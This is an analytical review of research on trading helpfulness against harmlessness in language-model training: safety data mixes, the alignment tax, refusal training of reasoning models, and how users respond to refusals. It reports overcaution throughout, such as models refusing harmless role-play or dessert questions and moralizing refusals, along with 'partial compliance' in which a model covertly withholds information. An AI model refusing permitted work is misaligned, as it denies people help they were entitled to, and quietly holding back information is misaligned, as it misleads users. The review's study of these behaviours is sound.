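Meta's researchers tested how much helpfulness a developer loses by adding safety data. Touvron and colleagues trained six models on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness samples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety samples. They scored each model's answers with their safety and helpfulness reward models. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose substantially and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The researchers suspect that helpfulness held steady because they already had so much helpfulness data. Even with all the safety data included, they had nine helpfulness samples for every safety sample, whereas Anthropic's base batch had almost equal amounts of the two kinds.

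The researchers say they followed their recipe for supervised fine-tuning in this experiment, so it is better evidence about the mix of data than about learning from comparisons, even though they present it as an experiment on RLHF. They also compared two models from the RLHF stage itself, one trained with prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers and one trained without them. Here too, the model trained with those prompts had higher safety scores, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness.

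False refusals did become more common as safety data increased. On ordinary helpfulness prompts they remained rare, at about 0.05% even with all the safety data. That is one request in 2,000, or 500 a day for a service that handles a million. The rate was much higher on 210 borderline prompts that the team had written to sound dangerous without being so, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of candy. An average over ordinary prompts barely registers such failures, but they are plain in the helpfulness scores of single answers that Touvron and colleagues published:

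| Safety data used | Jokes for a comedy roast | Playing a pizza lover | Taste of the dessert "sex in a pan" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

In the pizza example, the user asks the model to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is "an abomination", then invites her out for a slice. Five of the six models, including the one with no safety data, accepted enthusiastically. The model with all the safety data declined and objected to the word "abomination". Its refusal received a safety score of 0.70, lower than the 0.74 for the model with 25% of the safety data, which accepted. On the dessert question, even the model with no safety data answered badly, describing a spicy Thai dish, while the model with all of it warned against sexual activity with a pan.

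Meta found that the whole fine-tuning process cut the largest Llama 2 model's rate of toxic output on ToxiGen, a test of hateful language, from 24.6% to 0.01%. InstructGPT, trained without a comparable effort on safety, had shown no improvement on a different toxicity test unless the prompt included an instruction to be respectful. The tests and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if harm reduction comes from data collected for that purpose.

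### Stereotypes, truthfulness and privacy

"Harm" covers more than dangerous requests and toxic language, and harmlessness data may not help with other kinds of harm. In *More RLHF, More Trust*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the chosen answers, then applied either standard RLHF or direct preference optimization. They tested the models before training and after each stage.

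| Measure | Average change | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing immoral acts | 31% better | Imitation, then comparisons |
| Toxicity | About unchanged | The stages offset each other |
| Agreement with stereotypes | 150% higher | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | 25% lower | Imitation |
| Leaks of private information | 12% higher | Comparisons |

These are relative changes. In the morality test, the models initially failed to recognize 56.8% of immoral acts as wrong. That rate fell to 38.3% with standard RLHF and 40.3% with direct preference optimization, an average drop of about 31%.

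The morality and stereotype results may have a common cause. Every act in the morality test was wrong, and the models had to say whether it went against human morality, so "yes" was always correct. The stereotype test asked whether the model agreed with a biased statement, so "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that had only become more inclined to say yes would score better on morality and worse on stereotypes. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more likely to agree with users, but they apply this only to the stereotype result. If it also explains part of the morality result, the one clear improvement in the table overstates how much the models' moral judgment improved.

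Li and colleagues call their data general-purpose, but it comes from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of helpfulness comparisons. Most of the damage to truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping came from imitating the chosen answers, before the models had learned from any comparison. This is unsurprising given the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, since many of the chosen answers were merely the less bad of two. Li and colleagues found that 5.7% of the chosen answers were highly toxic, against 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen answers raised toxicity slightly, and learning from the comparisons brought it down again.

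Bai and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, and in their experiments RLHF made large models *more* truthful on a version of the same test. The gain increased with model size. Li and colleagues expect their own results to hold for larger models, but Anthropic's results on truthfulness go in the opposite direction.

### How much of the conflict comes from bad data

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which people have come to treat as unavoidable, is partly a consequence of poor data. Their best evidence is that words for some groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", appear more often in the harmlessness data, where workers were trying to provoke offensive replies, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness data. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but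 only 20% of those that mentioned older people, a difference that no sensible definition of harmlessness requires.

Removing every training prompt that contained one of 50 such words lowered the GPT-2 model's refusals of safe prompts from 34% to 23%. But its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%. With OPT both rates dropped by a few points, and with Pythia refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. The filtering mostly made the models less cautious in general. (The researchers intended it as a test of where the refusals came from, and not as an improved dataset.)

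Better data could therefore remove many of the silly refusals. As Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge, it would not remove the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness when a user asks for help harming other people, and a company still has to decide which comparisons to collect for those requests.

### Buying one benefit without the other

A developer that collects only helpfulness comparisons gets a more useful model, but one that will also help with harmful requests, such as a robbery. To make the model less harmful, the developer has to collect different data, write different instructions for raters and deal with the over-refusals that result. Developers can use the same training method for both goals, but they can pursue either one separately.

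This counts against the idea that companies adopted preference training for its usefulness and got harm reduction without working for it, but it doesn't show whether they wanted harm reduction. The results fit both the helpfulness explanation and the joint explanation, since helpfulness data alone made models useful but left them easy to misuse. They fit the pure harm-reduction explanation less well, since a company that cared only about harmlessness could have stopped at a model that refuses everything, and neither Anthropic nor Meta did. Both gathered far more helpfulness data than safety data. But this is weaker evidence of their priorities than it seems, because refusing is much easier to learn.

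Companies also had ways to reduce harm without preference training. Bai and colleagues tested a filter that measures how far the model's internal activity on a prompt lies from its activity on ordinary helpfulness prompts. With no harmful examples, the best version scored a harmful prompt higher than an ordinary one about 85% of the time. With ten harmful examples, this rose to 94%. A developer could put such a filter in front of a model trained only for helpfulness, though it would miss some harmful requests and block some innocent ones.

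The separation may matter less as models grow, because larger ones handle the mixture better. When Bai and colleagues made harmlessness comparisons count ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that large models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones and applying a different standard to each. Tanwar and Atanasova found a similar trend in one of their two model families, where the mixed reward model trailed the average of the two specialists by about 6 points at 135 million parameters, 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. The other family, based on GPT-2, showed no such improvement with size.

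Increasing a model's size can reduce the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but it does not supply a benefit that the training data leaves out. Anthropic's helpful-only assistant had 52 billion parameters and was still easy to provoke into harmful responses. If harmlessness data barely reduces a large model's helpfulness, even a company with little concern about harm has reason to add it, so we can learn little from that decision about how much the company cared.

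## What the training costs: measurements of the alignment tax

A company that gives up a lot of capability or money to make its model safer must want safety badly. If it gives up almost nothing, meaning the alignment tax is close to zero, its choice is consistent with almost any motive. Measured effects range from a small gain to the loss of two-thirds of a model's reasoning accuracy, depending largely on what developers train the model to do and how carefully they train it.

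### Lost performance, money and delay

Researchers usually measure the tax as a drop in test scores:

tax = score before training − score after training

When alignment training improves a model's abilities, the tax is negative, which is called an alignment bonus. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts only losses, so a model whose reasoning improves has a tax of zero. That suits the paper's aim of stopping safety training from doing damage, but it would hide a gain that gave companies a reason to adopt the training.

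Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, describes three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the end of 2022. The first is lost performance. The second, the development tax, is the money and effort that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and raters' pay. The third, the time-to-deployment tax, is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts alignment proposals in much the same way, by performance, cost and date.

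Leike also suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike puts the tax for writing four answers on a tenth of tasks at 40%. Only three of the four are extra, so it should be 30%, unless the four come on top of a first attempt.) Customers would notice this tax on their bills, but the experiments below all report test scores instead.

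### InstructGPT's losses and the pretraining mix

When Ouyang and colleagues first applied RLHF to GPT-3, its scores fell on several academic tests. SQuAD contains questions about a passage, some of which can't be answered from the passage. DROP questions require counting or comparing numbers in a passage. HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and the last test is translation from French to English. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with them. Higher scores are better.

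| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised only | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

The last column shows the models that OpenAI called InstructGPT. To produce them, the team added a third term to the quantity that reinforcement learning raises:

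score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model) + γ × log(probability of pretraining text under the new model)

The first two terms, the reward model's score and the penalty for drifting, are the same as in ordinary RLHF, with β set to 0.02. For the third term, the team drew passages at random from GPT-3's original training data, eight for every answer scored. This term rises when the new model gives those passages a higher probability, so the model keeps learning to predict ordinary text while it learns to produce answers that raters prefer. The weight of the third term is γ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary RLHF, and the team chose 27.8 for all model sizes.

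With the extra term, HellaSwag scores rose above GPT-3's. On translation, the model regained about 70% of its loss when the prompt contained no examples and 76% when it did. SQuAD scores recovered completely with examples but remained more than four points down without them. DROP was the worst case, with the model regaining about three-quarters of its loss with examples but only 2 of the 14 lost points without them.

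The supervised model in the table also did badly on DROP without examples, although it wasn't trained on comparisons. Some of the tax may therefore come from imitating contractors' answers. The table can't show how much, because reinforcement learning started from a different supervised model, which was trained on those answers for two passes instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in.

The team also tried the simpler fix of raising β on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The losses remained even at 100 times the usual value, and the reward fell sharply. Setting γ to 20 or more did restore that model's SQuAD and DROP scores. A likely reason is that the penalty only restrains the model's answers to customers' prompts, whereas the pretraining text covers everything else GPT-3 had learned. Training length also mattered. In a run twice as long that included the pretraining text, the small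 model started out ahead of GPT-3 on both tests and ended slightly behind.

Customers had little reason to notice these losses, because questions about a supplied text, the kind in SQuAD and DROP, made up only 2.6% of their prompts. Other abilities improved. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 56% to 67%. The contractors had put helpfulness first and the team had not trained the model to refuse, so the losses came from making the model more helpful and don't show what OpenAI would have given up for safety.

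### Computing, staff and months

Training the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a full day. Ouyang and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (0.13% of that amount) and RLHF with pretraining text took 60 (1.6%), which together is less than 2%.

The pretraining text accounts for a good part of the 60 petaflop/s-days, because it doubled the training time. OpenAI recovered most of the lost performance by using more compute, which was easy to do because RLHF needed so little to begin with. The team chose eight passages per answer as a compromise. With four, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text as training went on. In early tests, 32 seemed to give answers that raters liked better, but training took several times as long.

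Computing is the smaller part of the cost. Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, including the code, raters and researchers. Most of that would be the same for a model ten times larger, so the percentage should fall as pretraining becomes more expensive, although Leike expects companies to put bigger teams on bigger models. The process took about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the essay, OpenAI could produce a pretty good model in three months by reusing data and code. For a company with rivals, spending nine months may well have been a bigger disadvantage than using 2% more computing.

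Raters preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. That gave OpenAI a sufficient business reason to use preference training, even without considering harm reduction.

### Losses in small models and gains in large ones

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that the tax depends on a model's size. They tested a very mild intervention, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt made their smaller models significantly worse at writing short Python functions, but it made the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse, though changes in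 the test's formatting could raise or lower their scores much more. The researchers warned that methods more intensive than a prompt might still hurt performance.

Bai and colleagues then measured the effect of RLHF itself, training models on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text prediction. RLHF lowered the small models' scores, in some cases severely. It raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no examples and left them about the same when the prompt included some. The large models improved on every individual test except TriviaQA, which measures factual recall.

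Programming followed the same pattern, with a modest gain even though the feedback data contained hardly any code. Putting a couple of code examples in the base model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF, and when the prompt contained buggy code, RLHF gave no advantage.

The researchers mention two features of the experiment that may have favored large models. Their multiple-choice format, which spelled out the options, raised large models' scores and lowered small models' scores. They had also collected feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data looked more like what those models would write.

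Model size can't fully explain the difference, because InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters and still lost accuracy until OpenAI mixed pretraining text into its training. Anthropic didn't mix in any. On HellaSwag, RLHF alone lowered GPT-3's accuracy by about four points, while Anthropic's large models improved. The imitation stage, which Anthropic skipped, may explain part of the difference, and so may the format of the tests. Bai and colleagues point out that RLHF narrows the range of answers a model is likely to give, so rigidly formatted tests can measure it poorly. A model that has learned to write full, friendly replies may score badly on SQuAD, where the right answer is often a few words, even if its reading comprehension is no worse. But the experiments differ in too many ways to say which of these factors matters most.

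### Averaging old and new weights

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the tax during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to follow instructions, then trained it on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They used a simple form of RLHF in which the model writes several answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model learns to imitate it. As the reward rose, performance on reading comprehension and translation kept falling, while performance on common sense improved at first and then fell.

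The best remedy they found is surprisingly crude. They took the model's parameters, also called weights, from before and after RLHF and averaged them:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

One remedy for the alignment tax is to average a model's weights from before and after RLHF, with α as the share given to the later weights. If a weight was 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 after it, an α of 0.5 gives 0.4. A higher α keeps more of the reward and more of the tax. Every remedy gave up some reward, but for a given amount of reward, averaging lost less ability than nearly all the alternatives, including stopping early and penalizing large changes to the weights.

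Replaying pretraining text, which is close to what OpenAI had done, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues think this is because any practical sample covers only a tiny part of the pretraining data, about 0.01% in their case. They tested a model a fraction of InstructGPT's size, so replay may still have been a reasonable choice for OpenAI. Averaging only the lower layers, which handle basic features of words, improved both the reward and the test scores. The researchers therefore gave different groups of layers their own values of α, which also worked on Mistral-7B.

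### Refusal training on reasoning models

In 2025 researchers turned to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three finished reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters, to imitate safe responses to 1,000 harmful requests. The training used no comparisons between responses, so the results are about refusal training and only indirectly about preference training.

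They tried two sets of responses. DirectRefusal, which they built, pairs each request with the same kind of short thought and a flat refusal. SafeChain, from an earlier study, contains long chains of thought. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, followed in parentheses by the share of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
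|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% (60.4%) | 35.4% (0.8%) | 51.5% (30.8%) |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% (50.7%) | 40.4% (6.3%) | 54.6% (42.1%) |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% (29.5%) | 34.9% (1.2%) | 41.4% (30.5%) |

All three models came from the same ordinary chat model, which scored 40.4% on GPQA and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions. Training it to reason had made it much better at science and much less safe. DirectRefusal then erased the entire science gain in all three. Averaged over GPQA and two math tests, accuracy for s1.1-32B fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. On AIME, a math competition with 30 problems, its correct answers fell from 12 to 4 with DirectRefusal. LIMO32B had the worst trade-off with SafeChain, losing eight points on GPQA without becoming any safer.

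The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs, which shows that the different kinds of tax are only loosely related. The measure of harm is also rather strict, since Huang and colleagues give a question about what the "f word" is in Spanish as an example of malicious intent.

DeepSeek32B lost only one point with SafeChain, whose responses came from a closely related model. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write itself. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by having each model rewrite the safety data in its own words before training on it. When a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, they used the original text instead.

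| Model and safety data | Accuracy before | After original data | After rewritten data | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| s1.1-7B, R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| s1.1-7B, STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4% | 47.0% | 60.1% | 61% |

The accuracies are averages over four tests, one of which differs between the two model sizes. Models trained on the rewritten data were almost as safe as those trained on the original. For s1.1-7B, the share of safe responses rose from 38% to between 96% and 98% with the rewritten data, compared with 98% to 99.5% with the original. The gap was slightly larger for the 32-billion-parameter model, at 94% compared with 97%.

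Mismatched data thus explains most of the damage from DirectRefusal but not much of the damage from STAR-1, which contains longer, more deliberate reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports good results from safety data that the model generates for itself, but cautions that statistical closeness to the model's own output does not by itself determine how well the model performs after training. How much the training changes the model also matters. When Xie and colleagues froze the original weights of s1.1-7B and trained only a small set of added weights on the rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model's reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above its starting level, and 98.7% of its responses were safe. At least for this model, the alignment tax came from careless training and was not necessary for safety.

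Xie and colleagues also found that a model needs very little data to start refusing. Training on ten examples raised s1.1-7B's share of safe responses from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They take this as a sign that the model could already distinguish harmful requests and that training only had to activate this ability. But the model also began to refuse safe prompts that merely sounded alarming. It had answered all of these before training, and after ten examples it refused between 48% and 70% of them. Reducing these refusals took more data. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests and reasoning about why they are harmless, the model refused only 19% of the safe prompts.

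### Safety training alongside reasoning tasks

Sun and colleagues trained for safety and reasoning at the same time, using reinforcement learning with "verifiable" rewards, meaning scores that can be checked without a human rater. A program checks answers to math and code problems. GPT-4o grades responses to harmful requests on whether the model assessed the danger, avoided harmful content, acted consistently with its own reasoning and offered a useful alternative. The method doesn't compare pairs of answers, so it isn't preference training either.

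At each training step, the method works out one direction of change that would improve safety, s, and one that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that their product s·r is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety step:

corrected s = s − (s·r / |r|²) × r

Suppose a model has only two weights, r is (1, 0) and the safety step s is (−1, 2). This step would move the first weight backwards and undo the improvement in reasoning. Because s·r is −1, the corrected step is (0, 2), which leaves the first weight unchanged. The researchers prove that this correction prevents harm to reasoning if the steps are small, but only for tasks like those in the training data.

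The table shows averages over five tests of math, coding and knowledge, and over eight safety scores, for three small models that DeepSeek had trained to reason. (For the largest, Sun and colleagues print a starting safety average of 65.8, but the eight scores they list average 60.8.)

| Parameters | General ability before | General ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
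| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 60.8 | 94.3 |

The tax is close to zero on average, but some scores fell. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7. The correction also helps less than its mathematics might suggest. Switching it off lowered that model's scores on a math and a coding test by only 1 to 2.5 points. Leaving the reasoning tasks out of training lowered the math score by about as much and the coding score by rather more. Continuing to train on what the model should not forget seems to help a good deal, as it did for OpenAI.

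*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that safety training will "inevitably" cause. Results like these make "inevitably" hard to defend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, recommends measuring safety, raters' preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

By that measure, Sun and colleagues' method still makes a model less helpful, even if the model keeps all its mathematical ability. Their 7-billion-parameter model initially refused 4.7% of harmless prompts on three tests of over-refusal. Safety training raised this to 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced it to 22.3%, still nearly five times the initial rate.

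### Small open models and frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models that are very small by 2026 standards, and Bai and colleagues had warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. In their own experiments, preference training severely reduced the performance of small models but improved that of large ones. Xie and colleagues likewise found a smaller loss at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and they say that models with 70 billion or more still need testing.

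*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, includes measurements of models with up to 72 billion parameters. All of these models have a "dense" architecture, meaning that they use every parameter for every word, whereas most recent open models at the frontier are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time.

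The best evidence on a large model comes from Sun and colleagues, who applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while its score for safe reasoning nearly doubled, from 38 to 73. The loss on MMLU is small, but their main results for this model include no test of math or coding, where small models had lost the most. DeepSeek-R1 also dates from January 2025. For closed models such as Claude and Gemini, the researchers could test only the finished product, and the tax can't be calculated without the version from before safety training.

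The academic studies' training methods are probably as unrepresentative as the size of their models. Huang and colleagues added safety in a final stage that used a thousand refusals and nothing else. They describe their two-stage process as a simplified version of how DeepSeek made R1, but DeepSeek's own last stage trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. The largest losses therefore show what can go wrong when someone carelessly adds refusals to an open model, and are poor estimates of how much a leading developer's models lose.

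### What a low tax can explain

A low tax makes a method easier to adopt but isn't a reason to adopt it. If RLHF had taken 2% of GPT-3's computing and left customers no better off, OpenAI would not have used it. The company gained usability. Leike describes the tax on usability as strongly negative for most purposes, because pretrained models "aren't trying to help you", and thinks most customers would prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI spent much more computing on the base model's answers. This fits the helpfulness explanation well, but it is also compatible with the joint explanation, which requires a useful product too.

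The harm-reduction explanation predicts that developers would accept a sizeable loss in performance for safety. No company did so in these experiments, but companies hardly faced that choice, so the measurements rule out very little about how much performance they would have given up. OpenAI's losses came from training for helpfulness, and it worked to shrink them partly out of concern that developers might not adopt a method with a high alignment tax. Anthropic did train for harmlessness, but its large models lost almost nothing on standard tests. The models that lost half their accuracy or more belonged to academics, who didn't have to sell them.

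Harmlessness training seems to make models less helpful by leading them to turn away legitimate questions. Standard tests of math, science and reading can miss this problem because they contain few requests that a cautious model would refuse. Bai and colleagues' early assistants had the problem, recommending therapy to anyone who seemed unhappy. Leike likewise notes that InstructGPT's popularity was measured before any content restrictions, which could themselves reduce performance.

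How large an alignment tax a company can bear depends on its competitors. Leike thinks that even 10% might be too much for a model sold through an API, because customers can switch easily. The same company might accept a far higher tax on AI systems that do alignment research in-house. If that research would otherwise cost 1% of a new model's development budget, a tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%. Leike's example of the commercial case is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. The rivals attracted more users, though Leike notes that they also differed from DALL·E 2 in other ways.

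## How users respond to refusals and safer answers

When a model refuses a request, the user usually gets no help and may be able to switch easily to a rival model. Votes and experiments show that users dislike refusals, and chat logs show that some users stop talking to a model that refuses. There is much less evidence that people choose an assistant because it is safe.

### Votes against refusals

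Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) examined 49,938 of these comparisons, all from conversations with a single exchange.

Pasch distinguished ethical refusals, which a model gives for legal, moral or safety reasons, from technical refusals, which it gives because it lacks the information or ability, as it might when asked the current price of gold. Some answers contain only a disclaimer, in which the model mentions a concern or limitation but still attempts the task. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest of the data. The classifier sorted 88% of unseen answers correctly.

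| Type of answer | Share of answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Normal answers win only 36% of the time because a tie counts as a win for neither side. If 31% of comparisons end in a tie, two equally good answers will each win 34.5%. The last column excludes ties, which makes it easier to compare with win rates in earlier experiments. By that measure, ethical refusals did about as badly as GPT-3, which won 15% of the time against InstructGPT.

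These rates include cases where the other model also refused or added a disclaimer. Against a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons and technical refusals won 13%. Ethical disclaimers, which give a warning but still help, won 27%. After Pasch adjusted for the competing models, the length of their answers and how similar the answers were to the prompt, an ethical refusal still lowered the win rate by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical one.

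Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because users feel judged. The quality of the competing answers may also explain part of the difference. When a model declines to give today's gold price, a rival without live data can only offer an old or invented figure, but when a model declines to write a rude joke, the rival may write a good one.

Users were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was clearly sensitive. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects categories such as hate and violence, flagged 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Refusals won 11% and lost 43% on those prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on unflagged prompts. Among categories of reasonable size, refusals did best on requests about illegal activity, where they still lost more than twice as often as they won (34% to 15%).

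The unflagged prompts included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Because they made up 70% of the total, a developer could avoid much of the penalty by refusing fewer harmless requests, without giving any more help with dangerous ones. This has proved hard, and *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) still describes over-refusal as a frequent result of safety training.

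### Lost users and rival models

Voting takes little effort, and someone who votes against a refusal may keep using the model that gave it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, therefore looked at whether people continued their conversations. Simply comparing refused and answered requests would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whether or not the model refuses.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical prompt in another. Kireyev treated this as a natural experiment. The analysis took conversations with similar wording and risk scores, and compared how often users sent another message when the model's first reply was a refusal and when it was an answer. Adjusting for wording and risk made a big difference in some cases, such as Koala-13b, where the gap shrank from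 21 percentage points to 3.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The drop was smaller for later versions, at 13.4 points for November 2023 and 9.8 points for January 2024.

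The drop after a refusal also depended on who was using the model. For GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, it was 7.6 points in general conversations but only 2.9 in a sample with many risky prompts. With GPT-3.5-turbo, refused users may even have sent *more* messages, though the estimate was too uncertain to tell. When they wrote again, 78% of their messages repeated or escalated the refused request, which a company that counted only messages would mistake for satisfaction.

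Kireyev measured losses within one conversation, which are weak evidence about whether users cancel subscriptions. The conversations also came from two public research collections, whose users are more likely than ordinary customers to be enthusiasts or people testing the models' limits.

Some users who are refused can turn to a less restrictive model. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate how answer quality and the chance of a refusal affect which model people choose. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they refused more often than open models. Those refusals let lower-quality open models compete for risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could concentrate the market further in favor of proprietary models.

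These market shares measure choices on a test site, not sales. Still, the estimates suggest that proprietary developers were giving up some demand by refusing. This is consistent with the helpfulness explanation only if that demand was worth little to them, or if they were refusing more than they intended. The estimates also show that users chose the stricter models more often overall because the answers were better, so these developers could bear the loss.

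### Softer refusals and confident errors

A developer can also keep a refusal but change how the model delivers it. In Pasch's data, the win rate for ethical refusals was about 9 points higher for each additional standard deviation of length. Refusals that stayed closer to the prompt's subject also did slightly better.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants to rate eight exchanges each. The model responded in one of five ways: it refused flatly, refused with an explanation, redirected the user to a safer topic, complied partially or complied fully. Partial compliance meant giving general information about the subject without details that anyone could act on.

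The researchers gave participants an innocent or a malicious reason for each request but kept the request neutral. One participant might ask for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book, and another might ask for the same jokes to offend people. After each exchange, participants rated the response on seven-point scales such as helpfulness, satisfaction and frustration.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial compliance came second. It lowered ratings such as satisfaction and willingness to use the model again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Explanations and redirection ranked between partial compliance and flat refusal.

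The participants' supposed motives had very little effect overall, but those with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than those with innocent ones. This seems to conflict with Pasch's finding that users forgive refusals more readily when a prompt is clearly sensitive. The requests' neutral wording may explain the difference, because a refusal looks odd when nothing in them sounds dangerous. Participants were also playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to it.

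Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without disclosing the refusal. Some of its popularity may come from users not realizing that the model has held something back, a drawback that satisfaction ratings don't capture. A developer that wants its assistant to be honest as well as harmless would have to tell users when it withholds something, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage would then remain.

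Zheng and colleagues tested nine language models and found that they rarely used partial compliance when declining requests. The researchers also tested five reward models and GPT-4o as a judge, which often scored partial compliance lowest of all the refusal strategies. Several ranked flat refusal first when the user's motive was malicious. Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons almost never prefer a refusal, so these scores probably reflect safety data. Developers who train against such a reward model are therefore optimizing for more than what users like.

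Models also still tend to moralize. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 study of how open models refuse, found that with Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode turned on, bare refusals fell from 18% to 9%, but refusals that cited ethics rose from 75% to 83%.

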